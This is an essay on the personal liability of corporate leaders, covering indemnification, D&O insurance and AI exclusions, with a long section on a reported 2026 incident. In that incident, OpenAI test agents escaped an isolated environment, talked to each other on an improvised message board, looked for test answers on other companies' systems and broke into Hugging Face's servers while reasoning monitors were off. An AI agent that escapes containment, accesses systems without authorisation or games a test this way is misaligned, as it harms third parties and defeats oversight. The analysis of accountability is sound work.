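If patients sue the chief executive of the hospital-records company, the company may pay her legal fees and the whole judgment, provided she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was serving its interests, or at least not harming them. The company may pay a regulator's fine on the same terms. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was illegal. Losing the case or being convicted does not by itself prove bad faith. An executive can be grossly negligent and still act in good faith,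 so she can qualify for these payments.

In a derivative suit, the company may pay the legal costs of a director or executive but not a judgment against her, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains. The damages go to the company, so if it reimbursed her, it would be paying itself. Once a court has found her liable, the company needs the court's permission even to pay her lawyers. *The Rise of Shareholder Derivative Actions*, a paper by the insurance broker Gallagher, notes that the difference between derivative suits and other suits affects settlements as well as judgments.

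A director or officer who wins has a right to recover her legal costs, even if she wins only because the claim was filed too late. While the case continues, the company can pay her lawyers' bills, which is called advancement. She must promise to repay the money if she turns out not to be entitled to it. Financier Worldwide's *Director & officer indemnification and advancement provisions under Delaware law* (2021) says she generally has to repay only after a court finally rules against her. Most cases settle before then, so a company can spend millions defending an executive it has already dismissed and never get the money back.

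### What insurance adds

D&O insurance covers directors and officers against claims over their conduct in office. Section 145 lets a company buy it even for losses the company could not legally reimburse. A company that may not pay a derivative judgment for its chief executive can therefore buy insurance that covers the judgment. The company then receives money it could not have collected from her alone, though the arrangement looks like a loophole.

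One part of a typical policy, called Side A, pays leaders directly when the company cannot. Another part reimburses the company when it has indemnified them. Defence costs usually count towards the policy's overall limit. Most policies exclude deliberate fraud, but normally only after a final judgment has established it. An insurer may also refuse to pay if the company lied in its application.

### One $50 million judgment

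Suppose a court orders the chief executive of the hospital-records company to pay $50 million. The company has $30 million of D&O insurance, but her legal defense has already used $5 million of it. She has $10 million of her own that a creditor could reach. The table shows who pays, assuming no deductible.

| Case | Company | Insurer | Chief executive | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sue; the company is solvent and she acted in good faith | $25 million | $25 million | Nothing | Nothing |
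| Patients sue; the company is bankrupt | Nothing | $25 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Shareholders sue in the company's name; she was grossly negligent | Nothing | $25 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Shareholders sue in the company's name; the judgment finds deliberate fraud | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million | $40 million |

For the same carelessness, a director or executive can pay nothing or lose everything she has, depending on who sues and whether the company survives. How careless she was makes little difference to what she pays unless the court finds fraud. If her insurance policy excludes only fraud and crime, the insurer might still have to pay after a finding of bad faith, even though that finding removes the protection of an exculpation clause.

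Few cases reach a judgment like this, because both sides have good reason to settle for a payment from the insurer. A trial would use up insurance money on lawyers, and shareholders who proved fraud might lose the rest of it. A settlement of $25 million or less would cost the chief executive nothing.

### How often leaders pay

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched for every case since 1980 in which an outside director of a US public company personally paid damages or legal costs. Settlements rarely disclose who paid, so they also interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, along with insurers and brokers. They found 13 cases in 25 years, 10 of which involved failures of oversight. By comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004.

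Only one of the 13, *Van Gorkom*, followed a trial. That 1985 case led Delaware to allow exculpation. It settled for $23.5 million, but the directors had only $10 million of insurance. The family that controlled their company's buyer paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. The chief executive made the donation for several colleagues who would have struggled to afford it.

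In the other nine oversight cases the company was insolvent. Twelve outside directors of the telecoms company WorldCom paid $24.75 million, and ten at the energy company Enron paid $13 million, although there was no evidence that any of them had knowingly taken part in fraud. New York State's pension fund, which led the WorldCom suit, insisted on personal payments as a warning to other directors. Two directors of Ramtek, a computer graphics company that had bought no D&O insurance, paid $300,000 between them, plus legal fees. Some Silicon Valley companies in the 1980s went without insurance in the hope of discouraging lawsuits, but plaintiffs' lawyers could not tell which companies were insured.

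Black and colleagues also found that nearly all the directors who paid to settle had faced either a self-dealing claim or a claim that required only negligence. The standard of fault therefore affects who pays, but mainly after the company's money has run out.

Directors may have paid more in a later case than in WorldCom. In 2009 six former directors of Peregrine Systems, a bankrupt software company, agreed to settle for $55.95 million, and Mondaq (2009) reported that a large part would come from one or more directors' own assets.

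*How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) updated the figures using suits by investors who said a company had misled them. Among suits filed from 2006 to 2010, insurers paid the whole settlement in 58% of cases. No outside director had paid anything. Officers contributed to 2% of settlements, and half of those payments were $600,000 or less. Among suits filed from 2000 to 2005, outside directors had paid in 13 of 660 settlements. The 2006 study found the same number of cases in a quarter of a century, so it probably missed some, although many of the 2000 to 2005 suits settled after its search ended.

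Regulators make officers pay from their own money more often than investors' lawsuits do. Klausner and colleagues compared 65 pairs of cases in which investors and the SEC pursued the same people over the same conduct. The SEC imposed a fine or a ban in 60 of them, but officers paid towards the investors' settlement in only five of those 60. The SEC normally requires people who settle to promise that nobody else will pay their fines, and Britain's FCA bars firms from paying their managers' fines.

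These figures come mostly from shareholders' suits, so they do not show how often executives pay injured outsiders. Under Section 145, executives would probably rarely pay them while the company is solvent.

Insurance also affects how the law develops. Meta's insurers helped end that company's oversight case before the judge ruled. The case against Blue Bell's leaders, whose insurance Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) calls "skimpy", may instead end in a ruling that clarifies the law for every other Delaware board.

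### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Until recently, most business insurance covered losses from AI because the policies did not mention it. Insurers have started to change this. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that one faulty system can cause thousands of identical claims at once, and that insurers have little experience to use in setting prices.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. It defines this broadly as a trained model that can create content or responses, including text, images and computer code. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms:

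- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel).
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a company's products and completed work.

These forms apply to general liability policies, which mainly protect the company. They can still affect an executive, because a company that must compensate injured people without insurance has less money to indemnify her and is more likely to go bankrupt.

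In 2025, the insurer Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for D&O policies and two other kinds of cover. It applies to any use or development of AI, to the company's policies and procedures for AI, and to any breach of a legal duty concerning AI. A suit accusing directors of ignoring the dangers of their company's AI would almost certainly fall within the exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide, reports that several insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to D&O policies and warns that others are narrowing cover less visibly by rewriting definitions.

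It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the standard forms, but that some might hold back for fear of losing customers. No leading court decision had yet interpreted the exclusions.

Jimmy Heaton, an underwriter whom Garlick quotes in *AI governance failures are becoming a D&O liability risk*, argues that D&O policies cover poor governance even when they exclude the activity that went wrong. That may be true of a narrow exclusion, but it is hard to reconcile with Berkley's exclusion, which explicitly mentions breaches of duty.

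Suppose the hospital-records company uses AI to decide who can open which files, and the software gives strangers access. If its D&O policy contains Berkley's exclusion, the insurer pays nothing towards the $50 million. The chief executive still pays nothing if patients sue and the company can afford to indemnify her. In a derivative suit, or if the company goes bankrupt, she could lose her $10 million and the claimants would be $40 million short.

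Fenwick suggests that companies could fill such gaps with a captive, an insurer that the company owns. Section 145 permits this, but a captive's policy must exclude deliberate fraud and knowing violations of law that a final judgment has established. The exclusion is not required where the company could have indemnified the leader itself. The company would also have to put enough money into the captive before anything went wrong, or the captive would be of little use in a bankruptcy.

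### Whether the threat of a suit changes conduct

Leaders have reasons to fear a lawsuit even if someone else pays. Black and colleagues thought the main threats to an outside director who performs badly were lost time, aggravation and damage to reputation. To measure how liability affects conduct, economists usually compare companies affected by a change in the law with similar companies that were not. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the new law.

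The most useful study here concerns workplace injuries. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court explicitly held for the first time that officers owe the same duties as directors. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared injury rates from 2006 to 2011 at workplaces of Delaware-incorporated companies and at similar workplaces of companies incorporated elsewhere. After the ruling, rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8% to 11% relative to the others. In a factory where ten in every hundred workers are injured each year, that would mean roughly one fewer injury per hundred workers.

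The fall was larger at companies where no executive responsible for risk sat on the board. This supports the authors' explanation, because directors already owed these duties and the ruling changed little for them. The fall was also larger at companies that already had a system for managing risk, and smaller at companies that were short of money. The ruling came during a recession, but the authors found no significant difference in how the two groups' profits, share returns or employment changed then.

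The study covers only two years after the ruling and relies on injuries that employers reported. The injured people were also employees, whose injuries raise the company's insurance premiums and interrupt its work. This gives executives a financial reason to protect them, which may be much weaker for a hospital's patients. If the effect is real, though, it is good evidence that leaders respond to the possibility of a suit even when they are unlikely to pay.

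Much of the other research relies on universal demand laws, which 23 states adopted between 1989 and 2005. Under these laws, shareholders must ask the board to sue before they bring a derivative suit, even if asking seems futile. Delaware has no such law. If the laws made suits less likely, changes in companies' conduct afterwards should show how the threat of a suit had affected it.

Several of these studies suggest that the threat had restrained leaders. Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (*Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, 2025) found that after the laws, insiders' trades in their own company's shares became more profitable, and insiders sold more before disappointing results. Xie and co-authors found that companies had to pay more to raise money, partly because insiders took more for themselves.

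Others suggest it had made leaders timid or secretive. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* found that companies spent more on research after the laws and produced more valuable patents. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2017) found that companies disclosed more, but Xie's study found that the quality of their information got worse. Obaydin, Zurbruegg and colleagues found that share prices became less likely to crash.

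Some of these results may describe the same behaviour. Xie's study also found that companies took more risks, which could include the extra research. Investors can judge whether such risks are worth taking, but none of these five studies measured harm to people outside the company who had no share in the gains.

*Litigation pressure and pollution* (Ahmed and Mertzanis, 2025) measured an outcome that affects outsiders, the greenhouse gas emissions of large US companies from 1993 to 2020. It estimated that emissions were 48% higher after universal demand laws. That is a surprisingly large effect for a change in the procedure for shareholder suits, especially as it was weaker in the industries that emit most.

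All the research on these laws has a more basic problem. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, collected derivative suits against US public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of suits. Such suits were rare in the adopting states both before and after the laws were passed. A shareholder whose board refuses to sue can still challenge the refusal, and some states do not enforce the requirement. Toynbee (2021), a member of the team, says in a summary also titled *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* that more than 20 studies had relied on the laws. When the team looked for effects on accounting, disclosure, pay and governance, small changes in method made them disappear, and some of the apparent effects had begun before the laws were in force.

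Researchers who use the laws maintain that they made suits much rarer, and data that start in 1996 cannot show what happened in states that had already adopted them. But the critique is strong enough that neither side should base its case on these studies. Nor does the critique show that liability has no effect, because if the laws barely changed the risk of a suit, studying them cannot show what a substantial change would do. According to Toynbee, stand-alone derivative suits mostly concern executive pay, mergers and deals with insiders, so even a large fall in their number might be weak evidence about how carefully leaders supervise computer systems.

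### Recruitment and officers' exculpation

Black and colleagues wrote that fear of liability had long been a leading reason people turned down board seats, but their own count shows that this fear greatly exceeded the risk. The fear may matter more than the risk for recruitment, since a company still loses a good candidate who refuses because of a headline about WorldCom. Publicizing the real odds might help as much as capping damages.

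Delaware's 2022 decision to let exculpation clauses cover officers offers a rough test of how much companies worry about officers' personal liability. Supporters expected it to reduce insurance costs and help companies attract executives. Frankenreiter and Talley (2026) found in *Sticky Charters?* that surprisingly few companies had adopted such clauses more than three years later. If liability had been driving good executives away, companies should have adopted them quickly. However, changing a charter requires shareholder approval, and the clauses do not cover derivative suits, so some boards may have thought they were not worth the trouble.

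### A study that would settle the question

A convincing study would have to change leaders' personal risk and nothing else. For example, a legislature could make chief executives personally pay the first part of any judgment for careless security, up to a year's salary, and forbid companies and insurers to reimburse them. It could apply the rule immediately to half of companies, chosen by lottery, and to the rest three years later. Any difference between the two groups during those three years would very probably be due to the rule.

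Counting breaches would be a poor way to measure the rule's effect. Suppose 5% of companies have a serious breach each year and the rule cuts this to 4.5%. Researchers would need about 28,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one year, which is several times the number of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Companies also do not notice or report every breach, and a rule that punished chief executives might lead companies to report fewer.

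Researchers could instead scan companies' systems from outside and record which companies had left a known, serious flaw unrepaired for more than 30 days. About 2,300 companies in each group would be enough to detect a fall in the share with such a flaw from 40% to 36%. To test whether the rule makes companies timid, researchers could also record delayed product launches, research spending and how many candidates refused the top job. They should also count the security reports that reach each chief executive, because the rule could make security worse if it led chief executives to ask for fewer reports.

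Existing laws offer only weaker tests. Senator Warren's bill has a revenue threshold, so researchers could compare companies just above it with those just below it, but there would be too few companies in either group. Germany's NIS2 law covers many organisations, but it introduced new security requirements and new duties for managers at the same time. If German companies now repair their servers faster, nobody will be able to tell which change caused it.

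## How the standards apply to the leaders of AI companies

Nobody has run such a study on AI companies, but a July 2026 break-in gives a good idea of how exposed their leaders are to personal liability under current law. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost control of AI agents it was testing, and they entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. California has sued OpenAI over the incident but has not named any executive as a defendant. Florida has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, but mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users.

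### What happened at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but some reached the internet and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

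According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found Hugging Face users' login details on July 10 and were running commands on its servers the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible.

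A court would be most interested in what OpenAI knew beforehand. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, but the people on call decided the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI treated this as a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message board, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within days.

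OpenAI also had a tool that might have prevented the break-in. Its monitors read the reasoning that models write as they work and look for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most of the company's own coding agents, but not this test. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A defendant would reply that the company improved its monitors after the incident, so the July version might have missed more.

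OpenAI published two versions of its main admission on the same day. Its technical report, which Axios quotes, says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying blog post says they "should have". The blog post's wording is much more useful to a claimant, because negligence depends on what a careful company should have done.

### California's suit against the companies

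California sued on November 16, 2026, under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's earlier account, from August, differs from the state's on several points.

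| Issue | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Staff saw some, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand their significance | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped |
| Supervision | The monitors of agents' reasoning were not running | OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under constant oversight |
| Discovery | An internal alert on July 19 led investigators to connect the activity with Hugging Face the next day | OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it |
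| Cause | Agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape an environment that OpenAI had tested | The attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment |

The two accounts of the discovery may both be partly right. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI had investigated the strange activity and asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details, then learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI therefore noticed a problem by itself but needed Hugging Face's help to learn what its agents had done. Either way, OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

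The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, its business arm OpenAI Group PBC, and "Does 1-100", a standard placeholder that lets a plaintiff in California add people later, once it has learned their names or what they did. Executives could therefore still be added. Under the state's unfair competition law, courts have held individuals liable for unlawful practices they took part in and controlled. But in the complaint, the state blames "an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. That is a weak basis for suing a particular person, so the state would need to identify the people who made the decisions.

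OpenAI still holds most of that evidence. California alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. State Attorneys General (2026) had written to OpenAI on August 4 asking it to preserve everything related to the intrusion. Alabama issued its own subpoena later that month, and its announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), alleges a "complete lack of oversight". The headline names Altman, but the announcement describes a subpoena to the company.

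### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida filed its case on June 1, before the break-in. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Nine are against every defendant, including Altman, and the tenth, for fraudulent misrepresentation, excludes him.

The state alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. Its most specific allegation is that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, which cut months of safety testing to one week. The state alleges that when safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them".

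A decision like that would be strong evidence that Altman took part in the alleged wrong. The plaintiffs who sued Mark Zuckerberg over Meta's alleged concealment failed because they could not identify an occasion when he directed it. Florida has identified a decision that concerns the same conduct as its negligence claims.

The state also alleges that in December 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that when they asked for proof, they learned the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". These allegations could help prove that Altman knew about the safety reviews and was willing to avoid them, but they do not show that the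 missing reviews injured anyone.

In its gross negligence count, Florida alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of ChatGPT's dangers. It also alleges, in the words of the state's punitive damages statute, conduct so careless that it amounted to conscious disregard or indifference. A jury might find that Altman should have known of a danger without finding that he consciously disregarded it. For now, the state only reserves the right to seek punitive damages on this count, because in Florida a plaintiff must normally show the judge some evidence before claiming them.

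The consumer protection counts may be a greater threat to Altman. The statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and it treats a violation as wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. A Florida appeal court held in *K.C. Leisure v. Haber* (2008) that an individual can be liable under this law if he took part directly or had authority to control the practice. Altman plainly had authority over ChatGPT. But the federal judge in Zuckerberg's case, applying other states' laws, held that control alone was not enough.

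Florida's case also has weaknesses. Much of the evidence about Altman comes from magazine and newspaper articles, and the complaint does not quote a document in which he overruled the safety staff. The link to harm in Florida is incomplete because the complaint lists five people who used GPT-4o, but not the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University. If he used another version, the rushed launch of GPT-4o would be weak evidence that Altman contributed to those deaths.

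No court has yet considered whether the allegations against him are sufficient. OpenAI moved the suit to federal court in July, arguing that it raised questions of federal law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal judge sent it back to state court in September because she lacked jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

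Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction and added the Hugging Face break-in to its case. James Uthmeier, the attorney general, said Altman could join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down" (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that policies should apply to the whole industry. Altman does not appear to have separately answered the claims against him, and no ruling on the injunction appears to be public.

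### The suit against Alphabet's directors

In November 2026 a shareholder brought a derivative suit in a California federal court over AI at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a claim that the board ignored warnings about unlawfully training models on creative works, images and recordings of people's voices. Alphabet also allegedly misled the public, and it now faces a "tidal wave of litigation".

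Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's law on directors' duties should apply even though the court is in California. The shareholder has an advantage over those who sued Marriott's and SolarWinds' boards, because the alleged wrong is the company's own violation of the law, not a hacker's. The claim about voices and images may be easier to prove than the one about copyrighted work. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company collects certain biometric data, and a director can hardly treat compliance as a business judgment. American courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is lawful, so a director could honestly have believed that Google was allowed to do it.

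No Delaware court appears to have ruled on whether directors breached their duty to oversee AI. The Alphabet case could produce the first detailed ruling on how Delaware's standard applies to AI, but Delaware courts would not have to follow it.

### Why computer crime law fits badly

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's servers, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case, because the database, according to KQED, was not on the public internet. But the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in.

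The Act's offence of recklessly causing damage does not cover an executive who carelessly approved the test from which dangerous agents escaped. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but prosecutors must first prove that the defendant "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", and the executive did not intentionally enter Hugging Face's computers.

Prosecutors might argue that the agents were just tools. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and crashed computers. He was guilty even though he had not meant to cause damage. But he designed the program to enter computers he had no permission to use, while OpenAI told its agents to attack test software.

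One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". This does not establish the missing intent, because American law does not treat software as a person whose knowledge a court can attribute to its owner. If a human employee had written those words and continued the attack, a prosecutor could probably have used them against the company.

In Britain, a person commits the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. Another offence covers recklessly impairing a computer, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised.

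An executive's legal position would be worse if she approved another test knowing that agents would almost certainly break into somebody's computers. A prosecutor could argue that she intended the break-in because she knew it would happen. Eighty earlier losses of control would be good evidence of a risk, but would not necessarily make another break-in certain.

Hugging Face would have a similar problem if it sued under the American Act. Victims can claim compensation only from someone who violated the Act, and the Act expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. Ordinary negligence law would be a more promising basis for a claim.

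### The intrusion under each of the five standards

Delaware's bad-faith rule would probably protect OpenAI's directors. The company had a Safety and Security Committee, so shareholders could not easily show that the board had no oversight system. They would have to prove that the directors knew about the escaping agents before July 10 and chose to do nothing. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, so the directors probably did not either.

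OpenAI's directors would find it harder than most directors to argue that they were taking a business risk. When the company restructured in 2025, it agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety decisions. But carelessly breaking that promise would still not be bad faith. OpenAI is also privately owned, so few outsiders own the shares needed to bring a derivative suit.

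A second serious break-in would be harder to excuse, because the directors now know what the agents can do. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents. But the company has paused some training, tightened its controls and required monitoring of its more capable models. In Delaware, that response might protect the directors even if it failed.

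The officers would be at greater risk of liability under a standard of serious carelessness towards the company. Everyone accepts that the monitors were not running and that staff let the test continue after the June alert. OpenAI turned off the safeguards against hacking so that they would not interfere with the measurement. That does not justify leaving the test unmonitored, since a monitor can raise an alarm without changing what the model can do.

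Suppose that monitoring the test would have cost $500,000 and prevented four out of five break-ins, and that a break-in would have cost outsiders $50 million. If the chance of a break-in seemed to be 1% when the test began, monitoring would have saved an expected $400,000, so a careful company might have done without it. If the alert and the crash raised that chance to 10%, monitoring would have saved an expected $4 million, eight times its cost. Resuming the test in July is therefore much harder to defend than starting it.

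The missed signs in May, the June alert and the July restart all concerned a single hazard, as BP's mistakes at the Macondo well did. A court could therefore consider them together in a case against OpenAI and might well find gross negligence. But it could not attribute them all to Altman or the head of security without evidence of what each knew.

If Hugging Face sued an executive for her own part in the harm, its strongest claim would be against whoever approved the restart. Under California's rule, she could be liable if she had the power to stop the test and knew, or reasonably should have known, that agents were escaping. The claim could still fail, because courts there are reluctant to hold leaders personally liable for financial loss. In England, she would probably not be liable as an accessory, because she did not know that the agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face has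 been working with OpenAI on the investigation and has shown no sign of wanting to sue OpenAI's executives.

Criminal liability without knowledge does not apply, because no public-welfare statute covers AI testing and nobody died. If Congress passed a law like the one in *Park*, prosecutors would only need to show that an officer had the power to prevent the break-in. Altman almost certainly had that power. Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill would cover developers who should have known that their agents could hack. OpenAI could hardly deny that it should have known, because it was measuring how well its agents could hack.

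OpenAI's account does not say who had the authority to stop the test. The company is now writing clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the old rules were unclear. Laws that make named managers answer for systems would have helped most with this problem. Britain's regime for senior managers would have required the company to name a responsible manager in advance, but it applies only to financial firms.

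| Standard | Likely result for a chief executive on the public facts | The record that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | Not liable | Board and committee papers from May to July |
| Serious carelessness towards the company | Unclear | The decision to run the test without monitors, and who approved it |
| Own part in harm to outsiders | Probably not liable | Messages to her about escaping agents, and the approval of the July restart |
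| Criminal liability without knowledge | No offence applies | Under a future law, proof of who could stop the test |
| Named responsibility | No such law applies | The incident plan that was in force on July 5 |

OpenAI has not published these records. When the technical reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything. The records from the week of July 5 matter most because they would show whether anyone senior learned, before the tests resumed, that agents had reached the internet.

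### What the new AI statutes add

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer, but not from its executives.

The law also sets a high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. The best-known loss of control so far, involving the agents at Hugging Face, caused neither, so it was not reportable on that ground.

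SB 53 could still affect directors indirectly. It prohibits a large developer from disregarding its own safety plan, so a report to the board that staff are not following the plan is a warning of a legal violation as well as a business risk. That warning could appear in the quarterly whistleblower reports that the law requires developers to give directors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, similarly penalises developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The White House accord of September 2026 is not legislation, so it could not by itself make an executive liable.

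California's AB 316 is more likely to matter to an individual, because its wording is wide enough to cover a person as well as a company. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But it doesn't create a new duty, and a claimant must still prove negligence and causation.

### The arguments for and against personal liability

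Penalties of this size are unlikely to influence a company as valuable as OpenAI, which is worth more than $850 billion according to Florida's complaint. For a company that size, a $1 million fine is like a $1 fine for someone with $850,000. Justice Frankfurter's worry in *Dotterweich*, that companies would treat fines as a licence fee, applies even more here. A chief executive can't dismiss a ban or a large personal penalty so easily.

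Hugging Face also had no say in the risk and no share in any profit from it, which weakens the usual argument for protecting leaders who take risks.

The agents' unauthorised use of the internet in May was a specific warning before this attack. Florida's complaint also quotes a more general fear from 2023, when Altman gave "An A.I. that could hack into computer systems" as a reason to be nervous about the technology. Both weaken the objection executives will make, that nobody could have predicted the attack because it was new and the agents used flaws that neither company knew about.

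Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their models hacked real systems during testing. An executive could cite these cases to argue that she met the industry's normal standard. Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners provided radios, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The other companies' failures are better evidence that these agents are hard to contain than that OpenAI was careful.

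A more serious objection is that personal liability could make AI companies less open. Nearly everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own report, including that its monitors were off. An executive who could lose her savings over such a report would have her lawyers remove the most useful parts, or prefer that nobody investigated. Other companies would then learn less about how to prevent the next break-in.

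A legislature could reduce this problem by attaching liability to a decision rather than to what a company reports about it afterwards. For example, it could make an executive liable if she restarts a dangerous test after an alarm without finding out what caused it, and reduce the penalty if the company promptly publishes what happened. She would then have a reason to investigate before restarting and to disclose the result.

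The law would also have to stop companies from passing blame down to their staff. The staff on call on June 27 made a decision that now looks bad, and their names are probably in the records, but they did not decide to run the test without monitors. If the law punished whoever last had a chance to stop the test, it could punish the on-call staff and miss the people who had left them without the information they needed.
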